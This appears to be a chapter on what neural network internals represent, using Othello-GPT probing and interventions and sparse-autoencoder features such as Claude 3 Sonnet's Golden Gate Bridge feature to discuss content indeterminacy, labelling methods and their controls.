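It is hard to say exactly what the pathway from "princess" to "her" tracks, partly because nobody has a complete list of the properties a text can have. Board games are easier to study, because anyone who knows the rules can work out what is on every square after each move and compare it with a network's activations. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on the game of Othello. Researchers and philosophers have since used it as a test case for claims about what networks represent.

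Two people play Othello on a board of 64 squares. The game starts with two black and two white discs in the middle, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

### Training on lists of moves

Li and colleagues gave the network only lists of moves, such as "C5, E6, F5". It had 60 input symbols, one for each square except the four in the middle, and no information about how the squares are arranged, who made each move or what happens to the discs. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on a much smaller collection of championship games. In new games, the first version's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the second version and 93.29% for an untrained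 network.

Memorised games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy of the model without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves in Othello. Its error rate on games outside its training data was still only 0.02%.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the network to a crow that can hear two people calling out their moves but can't see the board. The crow begins to call out moves too, nearly all of them legal. If the players found two kinds of seeds laid out in the pattern of their current game, they would conclude that the crow had been tracking the board. Li and colleagues looked for the equivalent of the seeds in the network's activations.

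### Black and white, or mine and theirs

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. The best linear probes were wrong about 20% of the time, not much better than the 27% for probes of an untrained network. Non-linear probes, small networks with a hidden layer, were wrong only 1.7% of the time at best. They concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

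Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the problem was the choice of labels. They trained linear probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). These are the best results that they report for each kind of probe:

| Probe | Labels | Squares classified correctly |
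|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, theirs, empty | 99.6% |

The square D5 is an example of how the two sets of labels differ. It starts with a white disc. Black opens with C5, which traps that disc and turns it black. White then plays E6 and Black plays F5, neither of which changes the disc on D5.

| Position | Player to move | Colour of D5 | Owner of D5 |
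|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Black | White | Theirs |
| After C5 | White | Black | Theirs |
| After E6 | Black | Black | Mine |
| After F5 | White | Black | Theirs |

The disc's colour changes once, on the first move. Its owner stays the same on that move and changes on each of the next two, although nobody flips the disc again.

Simple algebra shows why linear probes failed with the colours. Let *o* be 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and let *t* be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when *o* and *t* are equal and white when they differ. Suppose the activations carry *o* and *t* along separate directions. A linear probe that reads them computes a score *ao* + *bt* + *c*, which must be positive for black and negative for white. The scores for the two black cases (both 1, or both −1) add up to 2*c*, so *c* must be positive. The scores for the two white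 cases also add up to 2*c*, so *c* must be negative too, and no choice of weights can satisfy both conditions. A non-linear probe can use |*o* + *t*|, which is 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one.

This also suggests why the linear probes were about 75% accurate. About 53% of the squares in these tests were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76% of the time. The linear probes had therefore probably learned very little about colour.

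Nanda and colleagues found further signs that the network computes who owns each disc. Some of its attention heads attend only to moves made by the player to move, and others only to the opponent's moves, so they switch between odd and even places in the list as the turn changes. Human players think of the discs as black and white, and Nanda and colleagues take the first probes' failure as a warning against projecting our preconceptions onto a network. They say the network's scheme makes sense in hindsight, because the rules are the same for both players.

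### Changing one square

To test whether the network uses the information the probes found, both groups changed the state for a single square and looked at the predicted moves.

After the moves C5, E6 and F5, for example, it is White's turn and D5 is black. White can play C6, which traps D5 against the white disc on E4, but can't play B5, because no white disc ends the line of black discs from C5 to F5. If D5 were white, C6 would be illegal because it would trap nothing, and B5 would be legal because it would trap C5. So if the network uses its state for D5, changing that state from "theirs" to "mine" should remove C6 from the moves it predicts and add B5.

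Li and colleagues changed the activations in small steps until their non-linear probe's output matched the new board, and repeated this in each of the later layers. They then counted the moves that the network wrongly included or left out under the rules for the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced them from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got equally good results by simply adding a multiple of their probe's direction for "mine" or "theirs" at every layer, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

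Li and colleagues had to repeat the intervention across layers. In one of their examples, the layer after an intervention restored the square's original state, and the change lasted only when they made it again in later layers. Those layers still have access to the list of moves, so the network can partly recompute the board.

### Several contents for one state

The content of an internal state is indeterminate when the facts fit several rival contents and don't settle which is correct. Othello-GPT is a good example because even its clearest state has rival contents.

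Nanda and colleagues traced how the network detects empty squares. In the first layer, attention heads pass on information about which moves have been played. The direction that carries this information is nearly opposite to the probe's direction for "empty", with an average cosine similarity of −0.86, where −1 would be exactly opposite. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the probe's direction encodes "not played". Outside the middle of the board, a square is empty exactly when its name is missing from the list of moves. At every point in a legal game, "E6 is empty" and "E6 is not on the list" are therefore either both true or both false, even though the first describes a board and the second describes a text.

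The same problem arises for every other square, because the list of moves fixes the whole board. If we say that a state represents D5 as mine, someone else can say that it represents the list of moves as one that leaves D5 mine. Landau and Keren describe the equivalent problem for perception, where a brain state correlates both with a dog and with the light the dog reflects.

The impossible boards are some evidence for the board description. No legal list of moves leads to them, so the altered activations have no list to represent, but the network's moves still fit the altered board. However, someone could apply the list description to each square separately, since some legal list would produce that square's state, even though no single list would produce the whole board.

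The network's workings also don't determine which square is which. If we swap the letter and number of every move, so that C5 becomes E3, every legal game becomes another legal game. We could read the network's whole board as its mirror image, just as we could relabel the slots of the modular addition network. Because Black always moves first, nothing in the data distinguishes "black" from "belongs to whoever moved first".

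Errors create a further problem. Suppose the state that normally occurs when D5 is theirs also occurs when D5 is mine and an unusually long diagonal has just changed colour. We could say that the state represents D5 as "theirs" and is sometimes mistaken, or that it represents D5 as "theirs, or mine after a long diagonal flip" and is always right. This is Fodor's disjunction problem, as in the earlier example of sawdust setting off the smoke alarm. More accurate probes cannot solve it, because the second description will always match the activations at least as well as the first.

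### What might fix the content

Philosophers have proposed several things that could decide between rival contents, and they give different results for Othello-GPT.

The simplest proposal is that a state represents whatever it correlates with most closely. This favours "mine" over "black" for the directions that Nanda and colleagues found. But it gives no reason to choose between "empty" and "not played", and it always favours the disjunctive content.

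Ruth Millikan proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and that it gets this function from its history, which in her theory is mainly evolutionary. In Shea's broader theory, learning can also give a state its function by stabilising whatever helps the system perform a task. Othello-GPT's training did something like this. The algorithm adjusted the weights whenever the network gave too little probability to the move that came next. A state that wrongly indicated "theirs" for D5 would tend to make the network predict illegal moves. Training worked against such states, so we can call the remaining cases errors.

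Landau and Keren discuss a well-known objection to historical theories of content. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally creates an exact duplicate of a person. The duplicate talks and acts just like the original, but it has no history, so on these theories its states have no content. Shea accepts that it would have no settled content at first, and says that it would acquire some as it learned from its surroundings. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to produce Othello-GPT's exact weights, every probe and intervention would give the same results as on the trained network, but on Shea's theory the states would not yet represent anything. If he is right, studying a network's activations alone can never establish what it represents.

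Another difficulty, more specific to neural networks, is that the training loss depends only on the network's final output. If the state for a square is often wrong but another part of the network compensates, training does little to correct the state. It is then unclear whether the state has the function of tracking the square.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, examines a third proposal, that a set of internal states represents something by sharing its structure. A rat's brain has place cells, each of which is most active in one location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together. The connections between the cells therefore mirror the layout of the rat's surroundings. But structural correspondences are very common. Distances between points in a frog's neural activity might happen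 to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, and nobody thinks the frog represents asteroids. Williams therefore adds two conditions. The system's processing must be sensitive to the relations between its internal states, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the relations between the things represented.

Othello-GPT has an internal structure that resembles the layout of the board. Li and colleagues plotted the probes' weights for all the squares and joined up the neighbours, and the result looked somewhat like a distorted board, even though the network was never given the layout. But the interventions changed the states of single squares, not the relations between them, so they don't show that the network uses this map. Williams makes the same criticism of the causal tracing experiments on facts about the Eiffel Tower.

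The fourth proposal determines a state's content by how the rest of the system uses it. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, so the later layers need each disc's owner but not its colour. When researchers change the state for D5 to "mine", meaning owned by the player to move, these layers produce the moves that would be legal if that player owned D5. This is the best reason to describe the state in terms of owners rather than colours. It does not help us choose between "D5 is mine" and "D5 can close a trap for the player to move", because the network uses the state in the same way under both descriptions.

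Differences in training can change how a network uses the same information. Li and colleagues measured how much each square's state contributed to a predicted move. In the network trained on random games, only the squares that made the move legal had much effect. In the one trained on championship games, many other squares did too, probably because expert players consider the whole board. A theory that bases content on use might therefore assign slightly different contents to the two networks' states, even where probes decode the same board state from both.

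### Harding's tests for representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns ideas that many of these theories share into experimental tests. She first stipulates the task the system performs, such as predicting legal moves, and a measure of how well it does. To test whether some activations represent a property, a researcher then takes the following steps.

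1. Test for information by training a probe for the property on some inputs and checking that it succeeds on others.
2. Test for use by changing the activations so that they carry less information about the property, while leaving other information alone. If the system uses the information, its performance should get worse in the way one would expect.
3. Test for misrepresentation by finding an input on which the system fails and changing the activations so that they indicate the property's true value, again leaving everything else alone. If the activations had misrepresented the property, performance should improve in the way one would expect.

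Othello-GPT passes the test for information, but the probes we allow determine which properties it has information about. Harding wants a probe to be a plausible model of how later layers extract the information. If only linear probes are plausible, the network has information about owners and very little about colours. If non-linear probes are plausible too, it has information about both. Harding treats linearity as a reasonable assumption that evidence could overturn. Nanda and colleagues use an example to show that it is not always obvious whether a representation is linear. A network that computes the gravitational force between two objects might have a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between them. We could call this a non-linear representation of distance, or a linear representation of the squared distance, which is the quantity used in the formula for gravity.

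A probe can also be too powerful. The activations preserve most of the information in the list of moves, and the moves determine the board, so a large enough probe could learn the rules of Othello and work out the board by itself. Non-linear probes were wrong about a quarter of the time on the untrained network's activations, so their success on the trained network couldn't have come mostly from their own computation. Even so, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, finds it far from obvious what one can infer from a successful probe. The same caution applies to probes that supposedly detect whether a language model takes a statement to be true.

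The interventions are good evidence of use, although they differ from those in Harding's second test. They replaced one value with another, whereas her test would erase the information about the value. In the position after F5, erasing the information about D5 should make the network's predictions for C6 and B5 uncertain, because their legality depends on D5. The network should still predict C4, which is legal either way. Predictions of illegal moves all over the board would count against the claim, because they would suggest that the intervention had damaged something else. Harding gives a similar example from language. After "the man with the children", a model that has lost the information about number should divide its probability evenly between "is" and "are". If it switched to "was", the researcher would have learned nothing about number.

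The third test is harder to apply because the network makes so few mistakes. A researcher would have to find a position where the network predicts an illegal move and the probe shows a square wrongly, correct the network's state for that square, and see whether the illegal prediction disappears. The championship network would be a better subject, since about one in twenty of its moves is illegal. The published interventions instead changed a true board to a false one. They show that the network would predict illegal moves if its state for D5 were wrong, but not that any of its actual mistakes happen this way.

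Yetman accepts tests much like the first two but leaves out the third, arguing that a test for representation doesn't need to mention error because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. Harding keeps it for the practical reason that people often study a model to find out why it fails. Her test also reduces the disjunction problem. Suppose correcting the state for D5 after a long diagonal flip makes an illegal move disappear. Then the later layers were using the state as "theirs", and the description "theirs, or mine after a long diagonal flip" doesn't fit how they used it.

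### Interventions that change two things at once

The second and third tests both require the researcher to leave all other information unchanged. Harding objects that common intervention methods don't ensure this. Li and colleagues used what she calls a gradient-based method, which changes the activations in whatever way most quickly alters the probe's output. It can also alter information about other properties. If it does, and the model's moves change, we can't tell which alteration was responsible.

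Othello-GPT provides a real example of this problem. Nanda and colleagues found that the network also encodes which discs the last move flipped. These discs always belong to the player who just moved, so they are always "theirs" for the player whose turn it is. When Nanda and colleagues removed the "flipped" direction for such a disc, the network's moves changed roughly as if the disc had not been flipped, with 0.49 errors on average compared with 1.69 without the intervention. Turning "theirs" into "mine" might therefore also change "flipped", and some of the effect might come from that.

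Harding suggests training a probe for each property that might interfere, and adding a penalty to the method whenever their answers change. In this case, the researcher would minimise

(error of the owner probe on the new value) + λ × (change in the answer of the "flipped" probe),

where λ sets how much the second part matters. Another of her suggestions is to use inputs on which the properties come apart. After F5, both D5 and E5 are theirs, but the last move flipped only E5. If the intervention works equally well on both squares, it probably doesn't depend on "flipped".

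Patching in activations from another game would not avoid the difficulty, because a different list of moves usually changes several squares at once. The method also assumes that the state in the other game is correct, which is part of what we want to find out.

These precautions work only if a researcher has thought of both properties and one can be true while the other is false. At every point in a legal game, "E6 is empty" and "E6 is not on the list" are either both true or both false. Harding says that if we can't change the information about either property without changing the information about the other, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent. She also says that her tests are not a full theory of representation and do little to settle such questions.

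### Shortcuts and local rules

Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT doesn't always work out the state of the board before it works out the legal moves. Researchers often describe the network as having a world model, and in the usual account, which *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) still repeats, it first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the probes classified all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer at which the predicted moves were all correct. From about the thirtieth move of the game, the predictions were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. It still happened when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that made each move legal.

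They suggest that the network has simpler methods for the endgame, when few squares are empty and a large share of those are legal moves. The probes also became less accurate then. The network may not need an accurate board because it has a shortcut, or it may have learned a shortcut because it couldn't compute the board accurately. Interventions after the thirtieth move still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the board has some effect late in the game.

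Another question is how the network computes the board. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a paper on detecting rule violations in the network, cites a post called *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. The post's title describes the view that the network has many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board, instead of one general procedure for flipping discs. One such rule might be that if the last move was F5, E5 was theirs and D5 was mine, then E5 has changed hands. Another rule would cover the same pattern one column over, whereas someone who knows Othello applies a single rule to both.

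If this view is right, the term "world model" needs some qualification. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) still credits the network with an internal model of both the rules and the board. Local rules are compatible with a model of the board. If the crow moved its seeds according to hundreds of special cases, the seeds would still show the position, and moving one would still change the crow's calls. But local rules do cast doubt on whether the network has a model of the game's rules. A network with a general rule for flipping discs should handle any line of discs, whereas one with a collection of local rules would fail in cases they didn't cover. It seems reasonable to say that Othello-GPT has a model of the board, which it doesn't always rely on, and to leave open whether it has a model of the rules.

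There is now stronger evidence that models trained on Othello have internal states matching the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal states to the board without supervision, and find that the models learned very similar features. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes earlier work that found linear board states in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. These results make it unlikely that only one network has such states. They are weaker evidence that the states represent the board, because seven models trained on the same kind of move lists could equally well share a representation of the lists.

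### A game on a real board

Li and colleagues asked whether a network trained on sequences relies only on surface statistics, meaning a long list of correlations that don't reflect the process that produced the data. The experiments showed that Othello-GPT doesn't, because it has internal states that track the owner of each disc, and changing them changes its moves as the rules of Othello predict. The experiments also corrected a claim about what these states represent, since "mine" and "theirs" describe the directions that the network uses much better than "black" and "white" do.

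These experiments did not settle whether the network's states are about a board. Suppose two people play on a real board while a friend types their moves into Othello-GPT, and the friend types C4 when White actually played C6. The network's state for D4 now indicates that the disc on that square has flipped, which matches the typed moves but not the real board. Whether the network has misrepresented anything depends on whether its states are about the typed game or the real one. Experiments on the activations could not tell us which, because the activations would be the same if White had really played C4. The difference lies outside the network, as it does for the beliefs of duplicates on Earth and Twin Earth.

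Williams shows that whether a network's answer counts as wrong can depend on how we describe its task. Suppose that Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A language model that still named Warsaw would be wrong if its task were to answer questions about Poland, but right if its task were to predict what people write. Williams argues that the first stage of a language model's training supports describing the task as prediction, because the algorithm responds only to which words come next. Othello-GPT was trained only in this way, which favours the view that its internal state is about the list of moves. But the program that generated the random games had to apply the rules of Othello, so the patterns in the lists result from how discs behave on a board. That may be part of the best explanation of why tracking a board was useful.

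For most purposes, researchers don't need to choose between the two descriptions. They can predict the network's moves with either one and get the same answer. But in the game with the typing error, the players would say that the network had the board wrong, and their friend could reasonably reply that it had made no mistake about the moves it was given.

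## The Golden Gate Bridge feature and the labels given to features

Unlike the squares of an Othello board, the properties of ordinary text don't come in a ready-made list. Researchers who study language models therefore often train a sparse autoencoder, which finds candidate features without any information about what they might represent. Someone then examines and labels each feature. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known of these labels, "Golden Gate Bridge", to a feature of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. Newer models have since replaced Claude 3 Sonnet, but researchers still label features in much the same way.

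### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder takes the list of activations at one place in the model, x, and tries to rebuild it from a few features.

1. The encoder gives each feature a number, fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢᵀx + bᵢ), where wᵢ is a list of weights and bᵢ is a constant. For most features this number is 0, which means that the feature is inactive.
2. The decoder multiplies each feature's number by that feature's direction, dᵢ, and adds up the results. With a constant b, the reconstruction is x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ.
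3. Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to reduce the average loss, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖.

The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty that grows with the total activity of the features, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose x is (3, 4). Two features that point along the axes can reconstruct it exactly with values of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. A single feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) can also reconstruct it exactly, with a value of 5 and a penalty of 5λ. If the model often produces activations like this one, training will favour a feature that points in that direction. The loss has no term for bridges or any other content. It also doesn't depend on what later layers do with the activations, so a low loss is no evidence that the model itself uses these directions.

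Researchers call the full set of features a dictionary. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token (a word or part of a word). Reconstructions of the activations from these features explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

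### What activates the bridge feature

Feature 31164353 in the largest dictionary is most active on passages that mention the Golden Gate Bridge. When Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Japanese, Greek and Vietnamese, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature in each language. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text.

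The feature activates more weakly on similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions, and other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations on a scale from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). The strongest activations got high ratings, and the ratings fell as the activations weakened.

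Templeton and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why the feature activates weakly on related things such as Alcatraz. The strength of an activation might represent how confident the model is that the text concerns the bridge, or how typical an example the text is. The autoencoder might have failed to separate the bridge from related things, or the label might be slightly wrong. A weak activation on Alcatraz is a tentative mistake about the bridge if strength represents confidence, but it may be a correct response to something broader if the label is wrong.

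The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because most of the text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature has nothing to do with the bridge. A comment on the post proposes hiding every activation below about half of the feature's maximum. Templeton and colleagues likewise think that very weak activations mean little, and point out that the largest ones affect the model's behaviour most. But the researcher chooses the half-maximum threshold, which isn't part of the network.

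### Amplifying the feature

Templeton and colleagues also fixed the feature at ten times its maximum value while the model answered questions, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, an account for the general public, calls the feature a concept in the "mind" of Claude (quotation marks in the original).

This experiment tests the label independently, because the researchers chose the label only from passages that activated the feature, then amplified the feature where it was normally inactive. The result also supports "Golden Gate Bridge" over "famous bridges", since the model's responses described the model as that particular bridge. But the researchers amplified the feature to ten times its normal maximum, so we can't infer from the experiment what a weak activation does when the model processes text about Alcatraz.

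Another feature from the same study shows how researchers can choose between labels more carefully, by testing cases that fit one label but not another. The feature was active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python code, which suggested the label "typo". It was not active on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so "typo in code" seemed better. But it was also active on a division by zero, which isn't a typo, so Templeton and colleagues settled on "code error". When they fixed the feature at a high value, the model predicted an error message for correct code. When they fixed it at a strongly negative value, the model predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without the error.

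### Making and scoring a label

Nobody can test millions of features by hand this way, so researchers have language models write and score most labels. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical procedure.

1. For each feature, collect up to 15 of the passages that activate it most strongly.
2. Ask a language model to write a short description of what they have in common.
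3. Collect 100 other passages, 50 that activate the feature to varying degrees and 50 random ones that don't.
4. Give a second copy of the language model the description, and ask it to predict which of the 100 passages activate the feature.

The label's score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives about 0.5. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses the same definition.

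The following counts are invented but follow the pattern that Templeton and colleagues describe. Suppose a researcher records a feature's activation on 10,000 passages, each with a single subject.

| Subject of the passage | Passages | Any activation | Above half the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Other famous bridges | 200 | 120 | 6 |
| Other San Francisco landmarks | 300 | 150 | 4 |
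| Anything else | 9,400 | 130 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 100 |

The labels "famous bridges" and "San Francisco landmarks" both include the Golden Gate Bridge. A label's precision is the share of passages fitting the label that activate the feature. Its coverage is the share of activating passages that fit the label. For example, "famous bridges" fits 300 passages, and 220 of them activate the feature at least slightly, so its precision is 220/300, or 73%. The feature activates on 500 passages in total, so the label's coverage is 220/500, or 44%.

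| Label | Any activation: precision | Any activation: coverage | Above half: precision | Above half: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 100% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Famous bridges | 73% | 44% | 32% | 96% |
| San Francisco landmarks | 63% | 50% | 24% | 94% |

If only activations above half the maximum count, "Golden Gate Bridge" is clearly the best label. Someone could use the feature with this threshold to search documents for passages about the bridge, and nine out of ten results would be about it. But the same label is misleading for someone who plans to switch the feature off and needs to know what else that might affect, because 400 of the 500 passages that activate the feature are about something else. A broader label would be a better warning, although "San Francisco landmarks" still covers only half of the passages.

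The standard score can also favour the wrong label. With the higher threshold, "Golden Gate Bridge" would correctly predict about 45 of the 50 active passages and nearly all of the silent ones, for a score of 95%. "Famous bridges" would predict 48 of the active passages and get about one silent passage wrong, for a score of 97%. Yet on the full 10,000 passages, "famous bridges" makes 208 errors and "Golden Gate Bridge" only 20. Most of the errors from "famous bridges" don't appear in the test because its silent passages are chosen at random, and few of those are about bridges. A researcher could fix this by including silent passages about the Brooklyn Bridge.

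If every activation counts, the label "famous bridges or San Francisco landmarks" scores 86%, compared with 74% for "San Francisco landmarks" alone. As with the states of Othello-GPT, adding an "or" to the label improves the fit but does not show that the feature represents such an odd combination.

Scores also depend on how strongly the test passages activate the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found much lower scores on random fragments of text than on a mixture that included the most strongly activating passages, though the features still scored higher than the alternatives it tested. The method does detect real differences between units. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports an average score of 0.866 for individual neurons in a network designed to have few active at once, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary network that predicts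 text equally well.

### How features split in larger dictionaries

The smallest of Templeton and colleagues' three dictionaries has one "San Francisco" feature. The middle one has two features in its place, and the largest has eleven, each for something more specific. Researchers call this feature splitting. Whether Claude 3 Sonnet has "a San Francisco feature" therefore depends on which dictionary we use, although the model is the same.

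The size of a dictionary also affects which things get a feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. A concept had roughly an even chance of having its own feature if its frequency in the training text was about one divided by the number of live features. By this rule, something mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. The absence of a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information. The model might also represent a concept by combining features, such as "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York state" for New York City.

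### Different random seeds

An autoencoder starts training with random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in another, and counted the two as shared if their encoder weights and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction.

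Dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, shared only 30% of their features. Dictionaries for Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, shared 42%. Among nine dictionaries trained for Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in each had no match in the other eight.

A feature can have a good label without reappearing in another dictionary. One feature had the label "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", with a score of 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Shared features had higher scores on average, but many features that appeared in only one dictionary also scored well. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of the features the model uses.

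The overlap was higher for autoencoders trained with the kind of penalty that Templeton and colleagues used, and lower for larger dictionaries. The dictionary with the bridge feature was trained with that kind of penalty but is about 250 times as large as the ones for Llama 3 8B, so we can't tell from these results whether the bridge feature would reappear with another seed.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

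Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the activations. A network with random weights has learned nothing and can't predict text. Yet in the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the feature labels scored about the same as those for the trained version. In the smallest models, the labels for the trained networks scored higher.

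The labels seem to have described patterns that were already in the text. A random network still treats the same token the same way each time, so one of its features can reliably respond to the word "bridge". When Heap and colleagues gave each token new random numbers every time it occurred, the scores fell nearly to chance. The random networks' features also tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, whereas the later layers of trained networks had features that responded to many. The Golden Gate feature is more like those later-layer features, because it responds to the bridge's name in several scripts and to pictures of it.

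Heap and colleagues' result shows that a label can accurately predict when a feature is active even if the network does nothing useful with that feature. On Yetman's account of representation, the random network's "bridge" feature wouldn't represent anything, because the network doesn't use the information the feature carries. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

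### The controls of 2026

Korznikov and colleagues made the autoencoder random instead of the network. In one version, they fixed the encoder at random weights and trained only the decoder and the thresholds for activation. In another, they fixed the directions in the decoder. In a third, they let each direction change during training but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more. They used Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, for their main comparison. These are the results for the third version:

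| Test | Fully trained | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Score of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Using one feature to classify text by topic, language and so on | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about a subject without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

They conclude that the usual tests can't certify that a dictionary has found meaningful features. This is probably right, but the directions are less random than "near random" suggests. A direction of length 1 with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of length 0.6 at right angles to that starting point, which training can adjust freely. The encoder in this version could also learn when each feature should be active, which is what labels describe. The version with a random encoder is a stricter test of labels, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

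Their experiment with artificial data is harder to dismiss. They generated activations by adding together a few of 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others, and checked whether four types of autoencoder could recover them. Three types recovered only 7–9% of the directions, mostly the common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four explained about 71% of the variance. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss most of the directions that produced them.

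Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 with different seeds, and found that about 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, while about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. Removing stable features from the reconstruction did far more damage to it and to the model's predictions than removing four times as many unstable features, which were active less often. The labels for unstable features more often described superficial things such as punctuation or parts of words.

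Together, the unstable features from one seed occupied much the same region of activation space as those from another, although the individual directions differed, so they were not just noise. This can happen because we can draw many different pairs of axes through the same plane and describe a point such as (3, 4) equally well with any of them. In artificial data, Gerasimov and colleagues put 20 of 100 known features in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 nearly always did. The network for modular addition has the same ambiguity, because each frequency has a plane and the cosine and sine directions are only one pair of axes for it.

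Stability also distinguishes a trained network from a random one better than labels do. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights, labels could still score highly, but the share of stable features fell sharply. Even after 10 billion tokens of training, about 8% of the trained network's features were still unstable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that good functional behaviour in a dictionary does not guarantee reproducible features.

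### One true decomposition or several

These findings look like failures if every network has one correct list of features. Barez and colleagues list splitting and instability across seeds among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders. Williams and colleagues question the assumption that there is one correct list, which they call the "One True Decomposition". They trace it to phrases such as "ground truth network features" and to the ambition of carving networks at their joints.

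Williams and colleagues compare networks with living things. One biologist studies how a neuron's firing contributes to an animal's behaviour, and another studies the ion channels that make the neuron fire. Neither way of dividing the animal into parts is uniquely correct, and the smaller parts are no more real than the larger ones. On this view, which they call explanatory pluralism, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand, predict and change what the network does, and different purposes may call for different decompositions.

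Pluralism explains feature splitting well. A small dictionary's one feature for San Francisco needn't conflict with a large dictionary's eleven features for parts of it, any more than a map of countries conflicts with a map of counties. A developer who wants to stop the model from mentioning San Francisco might prefer the small dictionary, while someone who wants to know which landmark the model is representing needs the large one.

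Pluralism explains differences between seeds less well. Two dictionaries that differ only in their seeds have the same size, training data and purpose, so the researchers' aims can't explain why the features differ. A pluralist can say that some of the dictionaries are equally good choices of axes for the same plane, which fits the results of Gerasimov and colleagues. But a pluralist can't excuse every failure this way, because the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues had a right answer that most of the autoencoders missed. We don't know whether language models have a right answer in that sense, and a pluralist still needs controls like random networks to rule out decompositions that only look useful.

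### Whether a formal specification avoids the problem

One response is to stop using labels. Feature 31164353 has exact encoder weights, an exact direction and measurable effects on the model's output. Researchers can agree on these even if they disagree about whether the feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge or something broader. Without a label, the weak activation on Alcatraz is a small number, and nobody has to decide whether it is a mistake.

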